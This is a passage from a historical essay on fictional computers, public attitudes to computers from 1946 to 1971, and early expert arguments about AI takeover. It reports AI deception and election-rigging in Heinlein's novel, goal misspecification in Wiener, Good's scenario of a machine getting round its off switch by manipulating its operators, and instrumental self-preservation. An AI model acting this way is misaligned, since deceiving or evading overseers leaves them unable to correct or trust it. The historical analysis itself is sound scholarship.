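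In the television episodes, contradictions make Landru and Nomad give off smoke or explode. In *2001*, HAL also faces a contradiction, but it keeps running the ship, a little less reliably than before, and most of its functions work perfectly while it kills four people. When Bowman tries to argue his way back into the ship, HAL tells him that the conversation can serve no purpose any more and stops answering. Bowman has to disconnect it by hand. The film is more plausible than the episodes, because contradictory instructions needn't make a machine stop and may only make it harder to predict.

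### Mike, who lies for his friends

Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which *If* serialized from December 1965 to April 1966, has a computer, Mike, that is at least as powerful as HAL and far more dishonest. Franklin nevertheless considers him perhaps the most sympathetic fictional computer of the period. Mike runs a penal colony on the Moon for the Lunar Authority, which keeps adding equipment to him until he becomes conscious. Only Mannie, the technician who repairs him, knows that he is. Mike is lonely and trying to understand humour, so he issues a janitor a pay cheque for trillions of dollars, and Mannie explains to him that some jokes are funny only once.

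When Mannie and two friends plan a revolution against the Authority, Mike joins in, largely for the company. He calculates their chances, spies on their enemies over the telephone lines and steals the money they need. He invents a leader for them, Adam Selene, whom the public sees only on video. He rigs an election so that the conspirators get the government they want. In the war that follows, he aims the loads of rock that the colony's catapult hurls at Earth.

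An official of the Authority could describe all this as an AI takeover, with fraud, surveillance and bombardment from space. Readers trust Mike anyway, mainly because Mannie, who is fond of him, tells the story and lets them in on each deception as fellow conspirators. The people Mike deceives are mostly the Authority's men, whom Heinlein makes brutal or stupid, or colonists who will supposedly be better off. If a colonist who had lost that election told the story, Adam Selene would seem sinister.

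Mike's motives are a better reason for trusting him. He wants conversation and someone to tell him which jokes are funny. Only living people can give him that, so he has a reason to keep his friends alive even when they are of no other use to him. Colossus needs people only to carry out its orders, and HAL thinks it can manage the mission without any.

That reason protects only Mike's friends, however, who are a small part of the colony. The other colonists don't know he is conscious, so they can't object to what he does. The conspirators rely on his estimates of their chances when they decide whether to risk a war, and on his count when they announce who has won a vote. If he altered the figures to keep the game going, they would have no way to find out. Heinlein's heroes are deeply suspicious of governments, yet they give one computer this much power because they like him.

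The rebels never have to find out what Mike would do with his power in peacetime. Earth's forces bomb the Moon near the end of the war, and afterwards the computer still handles its routine work but no longer answers to the name of Mike. Mannie keeps trying to call him. The new government starts without its most powerful member, so Heinlein doesn't have to show whether it would tell voters about him or keep hiding him.

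## What the press and the public believed about computers, 1946 to 1971

Americans read about a real "electronic brain" 22 years before HAL appeared. On 14 February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania and the US Army showed ENIAC to reporters in Philadelphia. Engineers had built it in secret to calculate the paths of artillery shells. It weighed 30 tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. The mathematician Arthur Burks announced that he would add 5,000 numbers and pressed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would need 30 seconds to reach its target. A person with a desk calculator took about three days to do the same calculation.

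### The ENIAC headlines

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, argues that the coverage of this event shaped public ideas about computers for decades. She studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, found among the documents of a later lawsuit, Sperry Rand v. Honeywell. She relied mainly on the headlines, because many readers skim only those. She noted the nouns, adjectives and verbs that writers used for the machine. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and writers repeatedly portrayed the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

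The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin described ENIAC as a 30-ton brain that "Thinks Faster than Einstein". The New York Post's headline began "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". The Philadelphia Record said ENIAC was going to end math and told children to tear up their books. The Los Alamos Times called the machine "a mathematical Frankenstein".

That last phrase sounds like the fear that Asimov complained about, but the rest of the sentence is pure admiration. The writer says that ENIAC does at once the calculations that would take a human brain countless days of headaches, and makes none of the mistakes. The writer presents the machine as a giant but doesn't suggest that it will turn on its maker.

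Martin doesn't say how many headlines fell into each category, but she lists 36 as examples. The largest group, with 11, calls ENIAC a calculator or computer. The "brain" group has eight and the "robot" group has five. One of the eight, "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man", refers to the inventor's brain. In the only listed headline that contains the word "conscious", ENIAC becomes "Atom-Conscious", presumably a reference to its work on atomic problems.

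She calls only two articles straightforward and unsensational, one in Scientific American and one by Douglas Hartree in Nature. That seems harsh on the New York Times, whose headline was "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Many papers did call ENIAC a brain, and some exaggerated, but a reader's first impression of computers depended on which paper they read.

### Corrections, and an official "brain"

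The people behind ENIAC tried to calm the public reaction from the start. The War Department cautioned that the machine did not replace original, creative thinking, and the New York Journal-American printed this warning under a headline about the Army's "Robot Brain". John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, made the same point to the Baltimore Sun. That autumn he also answered a letter from a high-school algebra student. He explained that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, so a person had to do the algebra first and then give it the steps to carry out. Faster machines, he concluded, would make mathematical training more necessary.

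In Britain, the Times followed up Hartree's Nature article on 1 November 1946 with a piece headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree immediately wrote in to object, and the paper printed his letter the next week under a heading that called the term misleading. But journalists were not the only ones responsible for the brain comparison, since on 6 November the government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research had announced the planned Automatic Computing Engine in a press release whose title called it "a New Automatic Brain".

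Alan Turing, who had conceived that machine, was more cautious then than he later became. That November, a newspaper reported that he rejected the idea that it could completely replace the human brain. He said the recent fashion for belittling human reason was a path that "leads straight to Nazism".

On election night in 1952, CBS television had a UNIVAC computer forecast the presidential result. With about 5% of the vote counted, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Eisenhower. Pollsters had not expected a landslide, and UNIVAC's own staff distrusted the forecast and held it back for two hours. It was very nearly right. The computer was in Philadelphia and the device in the studio was only a teletype, but the presenter spoke to it and called it impolite when it didn't reply. CBS's director of news, Sig Mickelson, later said the network had humanized the machine because viewers might not be ready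 for too much high technology.

So treating a computer as a person could make it less alarming. A presenter teasing a "brain" on air is different from someone saying that it outthinks Einstein, though Martin tends to count all such language as part of one exaggerated image.

### IBM and the fear for jobs

Once companies began installing computers in offices, the most common worry was unemployment. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) lists some of the magazine coverage. *Time* asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman. *Collier's* asked a few years later, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" *Fortune* expected "office robots" to eliminate the human element from clerical work. The computer consultant Edmund Berkeley had titled the first popular book on computers *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949).

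Workers also had reasons to worry. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of the historian Charles Yood, who came across boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases in IBM's archives in 2000. Before buying a computer, a company typically sent in efficiency experts, who asked employees to explain the duller parts of their jobs. Managers promised that nobody would be fired, but employees concluded that some of them would be. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that.

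IBM had been trying to reassure the public since the early 1950s, and the rest of the industry joined in, even testifying before Congress. One product of the campaign was *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy with Katharine Hepburn and Spencer Tracy. It was based on a 1955 play that, according to *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* (Mangrum, 2025), was the first to put a computer on the Broadway stage. IBM partly sponsored the film, lent the equipment and trained the operators. Tracy plays an engineer who installs a computer, "Emmy", in a broadcasting company's reference library, and Hepburn's librarians assume they are about to lose their jobs.

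The researchers do briefly lose their jobs, when a computer sends dismissal notices to all of them, the head of the network and Tracy's character, who isn't on the payroll. Emmy also goes haywire when someone types "Curfew" instead of "Corfu", and is fixed with a bobby pin. These mistakes were reassuring because they made it hard to imagine the machine replacing Katharine Hepburn's character. That may explain why IBM paid to be associated with a film in which computers break down and fire everyone, though it later asked Kubrick to keep its name away from HAL's equipment failure.

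After its machines tallied votes in the 1960 election, IBM ran advertisements that read, "Who won the computer battle last night? You did." The Computer History Museum cites them as an example of how IBM soothed people unfamiliar with computers.

The fear of mass layoffs proved largely wrong for the time being. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 20 companies where a large computer had affected 2,800 employees, and only nine of those employees had been laid off. Yood considers the figure a bit misleading, because some companies could eliminate jobs without layoffs by moving people to other departments and relying on women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

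Yood also thinks the image of the giant brain was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential in business. Ensmenger's account makes this doubtful. He finds that most of the resistance came from managers, whose authority was at stake as computers became tools for planning and control. A manager who expects to lose a department to the data-processing staff has good reason to obstruct them, whether or not he believes machines can think.

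### What the surveys measured

Robert S. Lee surveyed Americans' attitudes to computers in 1963 and published the results in 1970. He found two separate views of the computer, as a beneficial tool and as what he called an awesome thinking machine. These were not opposite ends of one scale, so a person could easily hold both. In *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (1987), Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson sum up the public's view in that survey as an "awesome but useful machine".

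Martin quotes five of the statements that made up the awesome thinking machine view:

- Computers can think like a human being.
- They make you feel that machines can be smarter than people.
- There is no limit to what they can do.
- "Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening."
- They are so amazing that they stagger the imagination.

Only one of these five statements is about fear. Two are close to compliments, and someone could agree with four of the five out of enthusiasm. None mentions a machine that disobeys, takes over or harms anyone, so a high score doesn't show that people expected a revolt. The statement about fear also uses the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain", so respondents who had never thought of a computer as a brain were prompted to do so and then asked if the idea was frightening.

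According to Martin, "a significant number" of people still held this view in surveys from 1971, 1981 and 1991, but she gives no percentages, so it is unclear whether she means something like 15% or 60%.

Other surveys provide firmer figures. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella group for computing associations, ran one with Time magazine. David Ahl repeated some of its questions in 1975, and Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) prints several of the 1971 answers beside the new ones. The Government of Canada (1972) published a survey of 1,030 people conducted in June 1971. *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reports on interviews with 980 adults in California in the summer of 1972. For *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (1974), La Porte and Metlay reinterviewed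 472 of those people in 1974 and added a new sample of 316.

| Belief | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can escape the influence of computers | AFIPS and Time, US, 1971 | about 92% agreed |
| Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | AFIPS and Time, US, 1971 | 54% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Storing and checking credit data is a good use of computers | AFIPS and Time, US, 1971 | 75% agreed |
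| A computer is an efficient mathematical machine | Government of Canada, 1971 | 60% |
| A computer is an intelligent machine | Government of Canada, 1971 | 16% |
| Computers have made life better | La Porte and Metlay, California, 1974 | 73% better, 15% worse |

The Canadian figures are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the public lived in awe of electronic brains. Fewer than half of the 16% who called the computer intelligent thought it more intelligent than the average person, which is less than 8% of everyone interviewed. About one in five thought of it as just another appliance. These answers aren't directly comparable with Lee's, because it is easier to agree that machines "sort of make you feel" something than to claim that a computer is cleverer than your neighbour. Canadians may also have differed from Americans, and eight years separated the surveys. But the gap suggests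 that the image of the awesome thinking machine was partly a product of how the question was worded.

Trends are harder to establish. In Ahl's survey, 37% of adults agreed that computers dehumanize society, compared with 54% in the 1971 survey, and he treats this as a positive shift in attitude. But his 843 respondents came from the United States and Germany, and about a third had training or experience in computing, so their views could already have differed from those of the 1971 sample.

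Most people, then, liked computers but had some serious reservations. A 1972 report on a national survey, published in the engineering magazine *Computer*, was titled *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*. In the California interviews, one of those concerns was privacy. La Porte and Metlay described twelve possible technologies, including nuclear power, supersonic airliners and drugs to control the behaviour of the mentally ill, and measured support for each on a scale from +3 to −3. Urban railways scored highest, at +1.83. Computer data banks scored lowest, at −0.79, slightly below altering people's inherited genes. By 1974 data banks had fallen to −1.38. In that year's survey, 42% said that more technology would make it harder to protect the privacy of personal records, and 32% said it would help. Privacy was the only one of ten public problems on which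 pessimists outnumbered optimists.

The data bank in the question only stores facts about how members of the public behave, so that government and business administrators can look them up. Californians were therefore objecting to how its owners might use it, which is the danger in Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall", where a state watches its citizens by machine. The interviewers didn't ask about a machine that might turn on its makers, so the result can't show whether people feared one. It does show that people could approve of computers in general and still strongly object to what somebody might do with them.

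### Journalists or researchers?

Martin argues, as she had in a 1993 article, that journalists created the image of the computer as an awesome thinking machine and that computer scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, reply that this gives the scientists too little of the blame. They examined *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from 1950 to 1975, magazines in which researchers wrote for engineers and for scientists in other fields. They found 1,240 relevant articles in *Scientific American* and about 600 in *New Scientist*, and closely read about 100 from each.

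Natale and Ballatore found three recurring patterns. Writers described computers by analogy with brains, children and living things. They treated present failures as problems that would soon be solved. They also argued constantly over whether a thinking machine was possible, which kept the idea in public discussion even when the sceptics had the stronger case. Natale and Ballatore call the result a myth, meaning a story that a culture keeps repeating, whether or not it is true.

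Some of the people who likened computers to humans were eminent. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers who designed the great computers had unknowingly copied their own brains. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955 that there was "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine", a claim that has held up rather well. Other claims were sillier. A 1960 article proposed that artificial intelligence might help to cure cancer because cancer could be considered an error in a control system. In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

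Researchers also spoke to the general press. In Time's *Machines with Experience*, Marvin Minsky, who later advised Kubrick on *2001*, says there is nothing special about intelligence or creativity. He suggests, perhaps only slightly joking, that the first intelligent machines may refuse to admit that they are machines.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different people at different times. The articles Martin studies date from 1946 and 1947, and the engineers she quotes had built a calculator and described it as one. Natale and Ballatore's study starts in 1950 and includes the founders of artificial intelligence, a field that got its name in the mid-1950s and whose members were trying to make machines think. Mauchly and Minsky could both be honest, then, when one denied that his machine thought and the other predicted that a later one would. Still, Berkeley's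 book title and the British press release show that even in the 1940s there was no strict division between excitable journalists and sober experts.

Each study also has little direct evidence of what the public believed. Martin infers it from headlines, and then from surveys that began 17 years later. Natale and Ballatore chose magazines with a largely expert readership, so few of the people Lee surveyed are likely to have seen the articles. They also picked the most relevant articles for close reading, which is useful for finding patterns but not for measuring how common they were. Some of the material they found was firmly sceptical. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and all of Niagara Falls to power and cool it.

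### Whether stories caused the fear

The most famous fictional computers appeared too late to explain the attitudes Lee measured in 1963. *Analog* began serializing *Dune* only that December, and Colossus and HAL came later. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* mentions four films that showed frightening relationships between people and new technologies, and the earliest two, *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, are from 1964. These works may have sustained those attitudes or given people specific images to associate with them.

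Earlier fiction could have influenced the people surveyed in 1963. Čapek's robots had been on stage for four decades by then, and the pulps had been publishing stories about mad metal brains since the 1920s. But the magazines had small readerships, and fiction about computers was not especially frightening just before the survey. Ascher, who reviewed it in 1962, thought that it no longer mainly emphasized fear and instead continually reminded readers that people are responsible for creating and deciding things. In "Graveyard of Dreams", one of the examples in the review, the inhabitants of a planet search for a wartime computer that they expect to solve all their problems. A young man they sent to Earth to study computers returns having learned that they are looking for a god, and that computers aren't clever, only the people who build them.

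Popular films had far larger audiences, and some of those featuring computers were comedies. In *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), Steve McQueen uses a Navy computer to beat a roulette wheel. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an essay on computers in film and television, notes that the scientist in charge talks about the computer's cortex and grey matter, but gives a qualified no when someone asks whether it can think. Anyone who believed the film would have thought computers astonishing and rather fun. That might help explain why people agreed that there was no limit to what computers could do, but not why anyone found them frightening.

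Headlines are a likelier cause than films or stories because many more people saw them, and Martin points out that Lee's statements match the images that newspapers had been printing for years. This argument rests on resemblance, however, and the match could have arisen because whoever wrote the survey questions had presumably read the same newspapers. Nobody had measured public attitudes before ENIAC, so there is no earlier figure to compare with 1963. By then people had also seen computers on television, read IBM's advertisements and perhaps watched an efficiency expert walk round the office. Press coverage was also mixed. In 1961, two years before the survey, Science News published *Electronic Computers Are Not “Think” Machines*.

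Fiction did give the newspapers some of their vocabulary, including "robot brain", which they owed to Čapek, and "mathematical Frankenstein", which they owed to Mary Shelley. But the influence was shallow, because "robot" had long been an everyday word by 1946, and a reporter could use it without thinking of Čapek's play. Some journalists did have science fiction in mind. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the magazine asks whether computers with brains like those of humans are "just science fiction". Someone who had confused the stories with fact would not ask that.

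To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask the same people what they watched and read and what they believed about machines, and they have attempted such surveys only since 2016. The Californian interviewers, La Porte and Metlay, did offer an explanation for the one strong objection they recorded. They noticed that the least popular technologies, including data banks, were the ones that had caused disputes in Congress and among scientists, and they concluded that the public had been following the arguments in the news.

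## How researchers used and rejected the stories, 1950 to 2026

Some researchers have named the stories they had in mind, though surveys can't show which stories, if any, made people afraid of computers. The earliest well-known case is Alan Turing, who listed "The Book of the Machines", the treatise in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, in the bibliography of his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He mentioned the novel on the radio the next year. His mother remembered that he was particularly fond of it, and she thought it might have started him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine.

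### Turing and *Erewhon*

Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. He asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider what would happen if somebody built them. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

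He also expected machines to do more than cause unemployment. Once they began to think, he thought, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them at some stage "to take control, in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

This argument has a gap, because a machine could be cleverer than its owner and still obey. Butler's answer was that people come to depend on their machines and can't do without them. Turing's reference to *Erewhon* may stand in for this step, which he didn't spell out. If so, he meant the novel's treatise rather than its plot. The Creativity Post's *Intelligent Machinery Revisited* points out that the machines in the novel never take control, because the Erewhonians destroy them first.

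In another BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He said the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

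Readers disagree about how seriously to take Turing's prediction. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats his mention of Butler's satire as a sign that he was being ironic. On this reading, he was making fun of British newspapers, which had been warning that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, also thinks Turing was gently mocking, though partly serious. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, takes the prediction at face value, but his quotation of it stops just before the words about *Erewhon*.

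The case for irony has a factual problem. The Oxford article attaches the reference to *Erewhon* to the passage about pigs and rats, which comes from the other broadcast, and Proudfoot also runs the two talks together. Turing was certainly enjoying himself, but he seems to have been joking about human dignity and not about what machines would be able to do. He had been teasing intellectuals for years. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that the people in charge of the new computers might protect their jobs with "well chosen gibberish". He could laugh at how people would react to his predictions and still believe them.

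The Oxford article adds that Turing thought it would be at least a hundred years before a computer passed his test for thinking, and that progress since 1952 gave no reason to doubt him. That view was defensible in 2018 but no longer is.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, also started from Butler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they believed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it.

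His counterexample was a checkers program that scored each possible move on several weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move. Suppose, with invented figures, that a piece is worth 3 points and a free square is worth 1. A move that wins a piece but gives up two free squares scores 3 − 2 = 1. From time to time the program stopped playing to review past games and changed the weights to fit the ones that had ended in a win. If it doubled the value of a free square, the same move would score 3 − 4 = −1, and the program would avoid it. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

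Wiener conceded that people could probably work out eventually why such a machine did what it did, but he worried about the delay. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, and a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even with perfect brakes. If a machine acts faster than its operators can understand it, they may not know when to turn it off.

Wiener then turned to tales of magic, including "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In the second, a man wishes on a talisman for £200, without specifying that his son must stay alive. An official from the factory where his son works then reports that machinery has killed the son, and gives the father £200 in consolation. Wiener argued that machines, like the magic in these tales, carry out requests literally. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize production, whose owner goes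 bankrupt before discovering that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier.

Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to teach it anything would wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not just something that resembles it.

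Wiener returned to the theme in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he asks what happens when we leave a decision to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine" and must ask it the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it will answer them.

None of these tales of magic is about a machine. Williamson's humanoids and Sheckley's watchbirds would have suited Wiener's purpose at least as well, but he chose stories that readers of *Science* were likely to know. He also didn't need them as evidence, since his argument about delay doesn't depend on Jacobs's story.

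### "A machine is not a genie"

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from the programmer's by following rules. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

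Samuel was right that Wiener's machines have no will, but Wiener hadn't said they needed one to cause harm. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory goes bankrupt because the factory does only what he programmed it to do. Samuel also conceded most of Wiener's argument by allowing machines "subsidiary intentions", since these are steps that a programmer doesn't write down and may not foresee. A machine told to win a war game could derive many such steps.

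Samuel didn't change his mind. In draft comments on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed and contrasted it with the "almost paranoid obsession" of Wiener's later work. He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was unworried even though he expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had considered beyond them.

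The two men's views were closer than this sounds, since both blamed people for setting the wrong purposes. They disagreed about whether people would notice in time to correct those purposes. That depends on the machine, and with the computers of 1981 people usually could.

In the earlier paper, Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. By 1960 Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat Samuel himself, and it may well have alarmed Wiener more than any story did.

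### Good takes science fiction seriously

Most later writers on AI takeover have started from an argument by I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, which might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", the same aim Williamson had given his humanoids twelve years earlier.

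Good (1965) put the argument more carefully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

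Good's argument depends on whether each machine can build one better than itself. John von Neumann, another founder of computing, had suggested in 1949 that there was a critical level of complexity below which machines could build only simpler machines. Above it, each could build a more complex one, and the process could become explosive. To use invented figures, if each machine is 5 per cent more capable than its designer, the fiftieth successor is about eleven times as capable as the first machine. If each is 5 per cent less capable, the fiftieth has less than a tenth of the first machine's ability. Good described what might happen if machines passed the critical level, but he didn't show that they would.

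Good expected machines to design better machines soon. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. Its builders would educate it, teach it how it worked, and ask it for a better design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

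In the 1965 paper, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He finds it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction makes this point, and adds that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". This documents a link between fiction and expert argument, but the link is loose because Good names no story and includes no fiction in his long list of references. John W. Campbell had described a chain of machines designing better machines in "The Last Evolution" in 1932, but nothing in Good's paper shows that he had read it.

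Good describes one plot, without giving its title, in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. He treats this as an objection to his own theory, not as a prediction. He answers that people could let the machine add new equipment to itself, so that it would improve gradually without being replaced.

Sometimes an expert described an idea before a novelist did. In 1962 Good suggested that if America and Russia each built such a machine, the two might hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together. He thought this a possible route to world government, and wrote, "Oracles of the world unite!" Four years later D. F. Jones had the machines Colossus and Guardian do much the same thing, with worse results. No document shows that Jones had read Good, and both could have reached the idea by thinking about the Cold War.

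By 1970 Good was less optimistic that people could keep control. He thought the machine could bypass the off switch that Turing had mentioned. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned. He wrote that people therefore had to monitor the machines' motivation, as they do with politicians.

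### The case against fictional evidence

Good wanted more people to take science fiction seriously, but by the 2000s some people who feared an AI takeover wished others would stop bringing up the stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since about 2000 that advanced AI could destroy humanity, found that more than half the people he told about the subject replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

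Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, objects to treating stories as evidence because storytellers choose events that make a good story. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without anything replacing it. Bostrom adds that this may be much more probable than a war in which heroes beat the robots, but it would be dull to watch.

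A novelist also has to pick one outcome, whereas a forecaster can give one outcome 30 per cent and another 20 per cent, and each detail the novelist adds makes the whole story less likely. Yudkowsky treats a detailed plot such as that of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a proposition of about 100 bits, so its odds before any evidence are about one in 2 to the power of 100, or one in a million trillion trillion. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits would bring them to one in four, and ten more would make the plot nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is needed just to make the plot worth considering, and somebody who starts by asking whether the film will come true has skipped that step.

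The figures are only illustrative, but the error he describes is real. People who saw *The Terminator* don't think it happened, but when they ask whether building a very smart AI didn't "lead to nuclear war" in the film, they treat it as if it had happened on another planet. They then discuss the film's question of who would win a war between humans and machines, and forget to ask what different kinds of mind somebody might build. Yudkowsky caught himself making a similar mistake when he defended a view about brain implants by protesting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware.

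He is less convincing about the size of the effect. He relies on general research showing that briefly seeing a word can shift people's estimates, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of that kind. He gives no data on how films affect beliefs about AI.

Yudkowsky's objection doesn't count for much against Wiener or Good, because neither gave a story's outcome as a reason to expect the same outcome in reality. Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw" to explain an argument he had made on other grounds, and Good used a plot to test an argument. Muehlhauser, who shares many of Yudkowsky's concerns, lists *R.U.R.*, "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* in his timeline among the sources of early ideas about AI risk.

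Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the subject in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say science fiction authors are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets". H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but wrongly had them burn for days. If President Roosevelt had first met the idea in that novel, he might have dismissed the letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged him to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend ignoring fiction in nearly all cases and looking at the technology itself.

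*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile review of their book, complains that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely about an imaginary AI called Sable. The complaint is fair by the standards of 2007, because the Sable story also follows one possible future and may make it seem more probable than it is. But the complaint is about how the book persuades people, and the argument that the story illustrates could still be right.

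### "Only science fiction"

Sceptics have often used the stories against people who worry about AI. The Oxford article says that "horror fictions" risk drowning out sane voices. IET's *Don't panic about Skynet-style superintelligence* says the threat would be much harder to explain without the doomsday plots written since Čapek. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, compares people who fear ultraintelligent machines to someone who imagines monsters in a dark room instead of turning on the light. He dates this "old fear" to Good in the 1960s, but it is about a century older.

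The charge can mean two things. One is that a machine takeover is unlikely because it happens in films. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent, then learns that hundreds of films depict one. Studios would make those films whether the real chance was 1 per cent or 50, because a rebellious machine makes a better plot than an obedient one. Since the films are about equally likely in either case, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. For the same reason, watching *2001* should not raise it.

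The other meaning is that people fear takeover because of the films, so their fear isn't evidence that it will happen. This is a better objection, and it may be true of many people. If it were true of the experts, we would have less reason to trust their judgement, but it still wouldn't show what was wrong with their arguments. The documents also don't support it very well for Wiener and Good, since Wiener's argument came from learning machines and control theory, and Good's starts from a definition.

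Floridi also claims that true AI is "utterly implausible". This claim has nothing to do with fiction and would answer Good if it were correct, but it has become much harder to defend since he made it.

People also use "science fiction" to mean something they haven't seen working. Reynolds (2023), writing about American defence circles, quotes the retired Air Force general John Shanahan, who wanted the armed forces to adopt military AI and told Congress that people had to believe it was "real and not just science fiction". According to Reynolds, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, uses the *Terminator* films as a focal point for thinking about the dangers of military competition, which is the habit Yudkowsky warned about.

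### Which plots resemble the arguments

The machine that follows its orders too literally is the closest match to later concerns about AI risk. Muehlhauser connects Williamson's humanoids with what Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its makers would hate. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong was surprised by how much of the 1960 article overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk. This suggests that some people there had reached the same ideas without reading Wiener.

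HAL's orders conflicted, and the instructions developers give their systems today can conflict too. Asimov's Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" protect themselves because they think humanity would be worse off without them. Researchers now call this kind of self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other aim. A machine with no fear of death might still resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish its work afterward.

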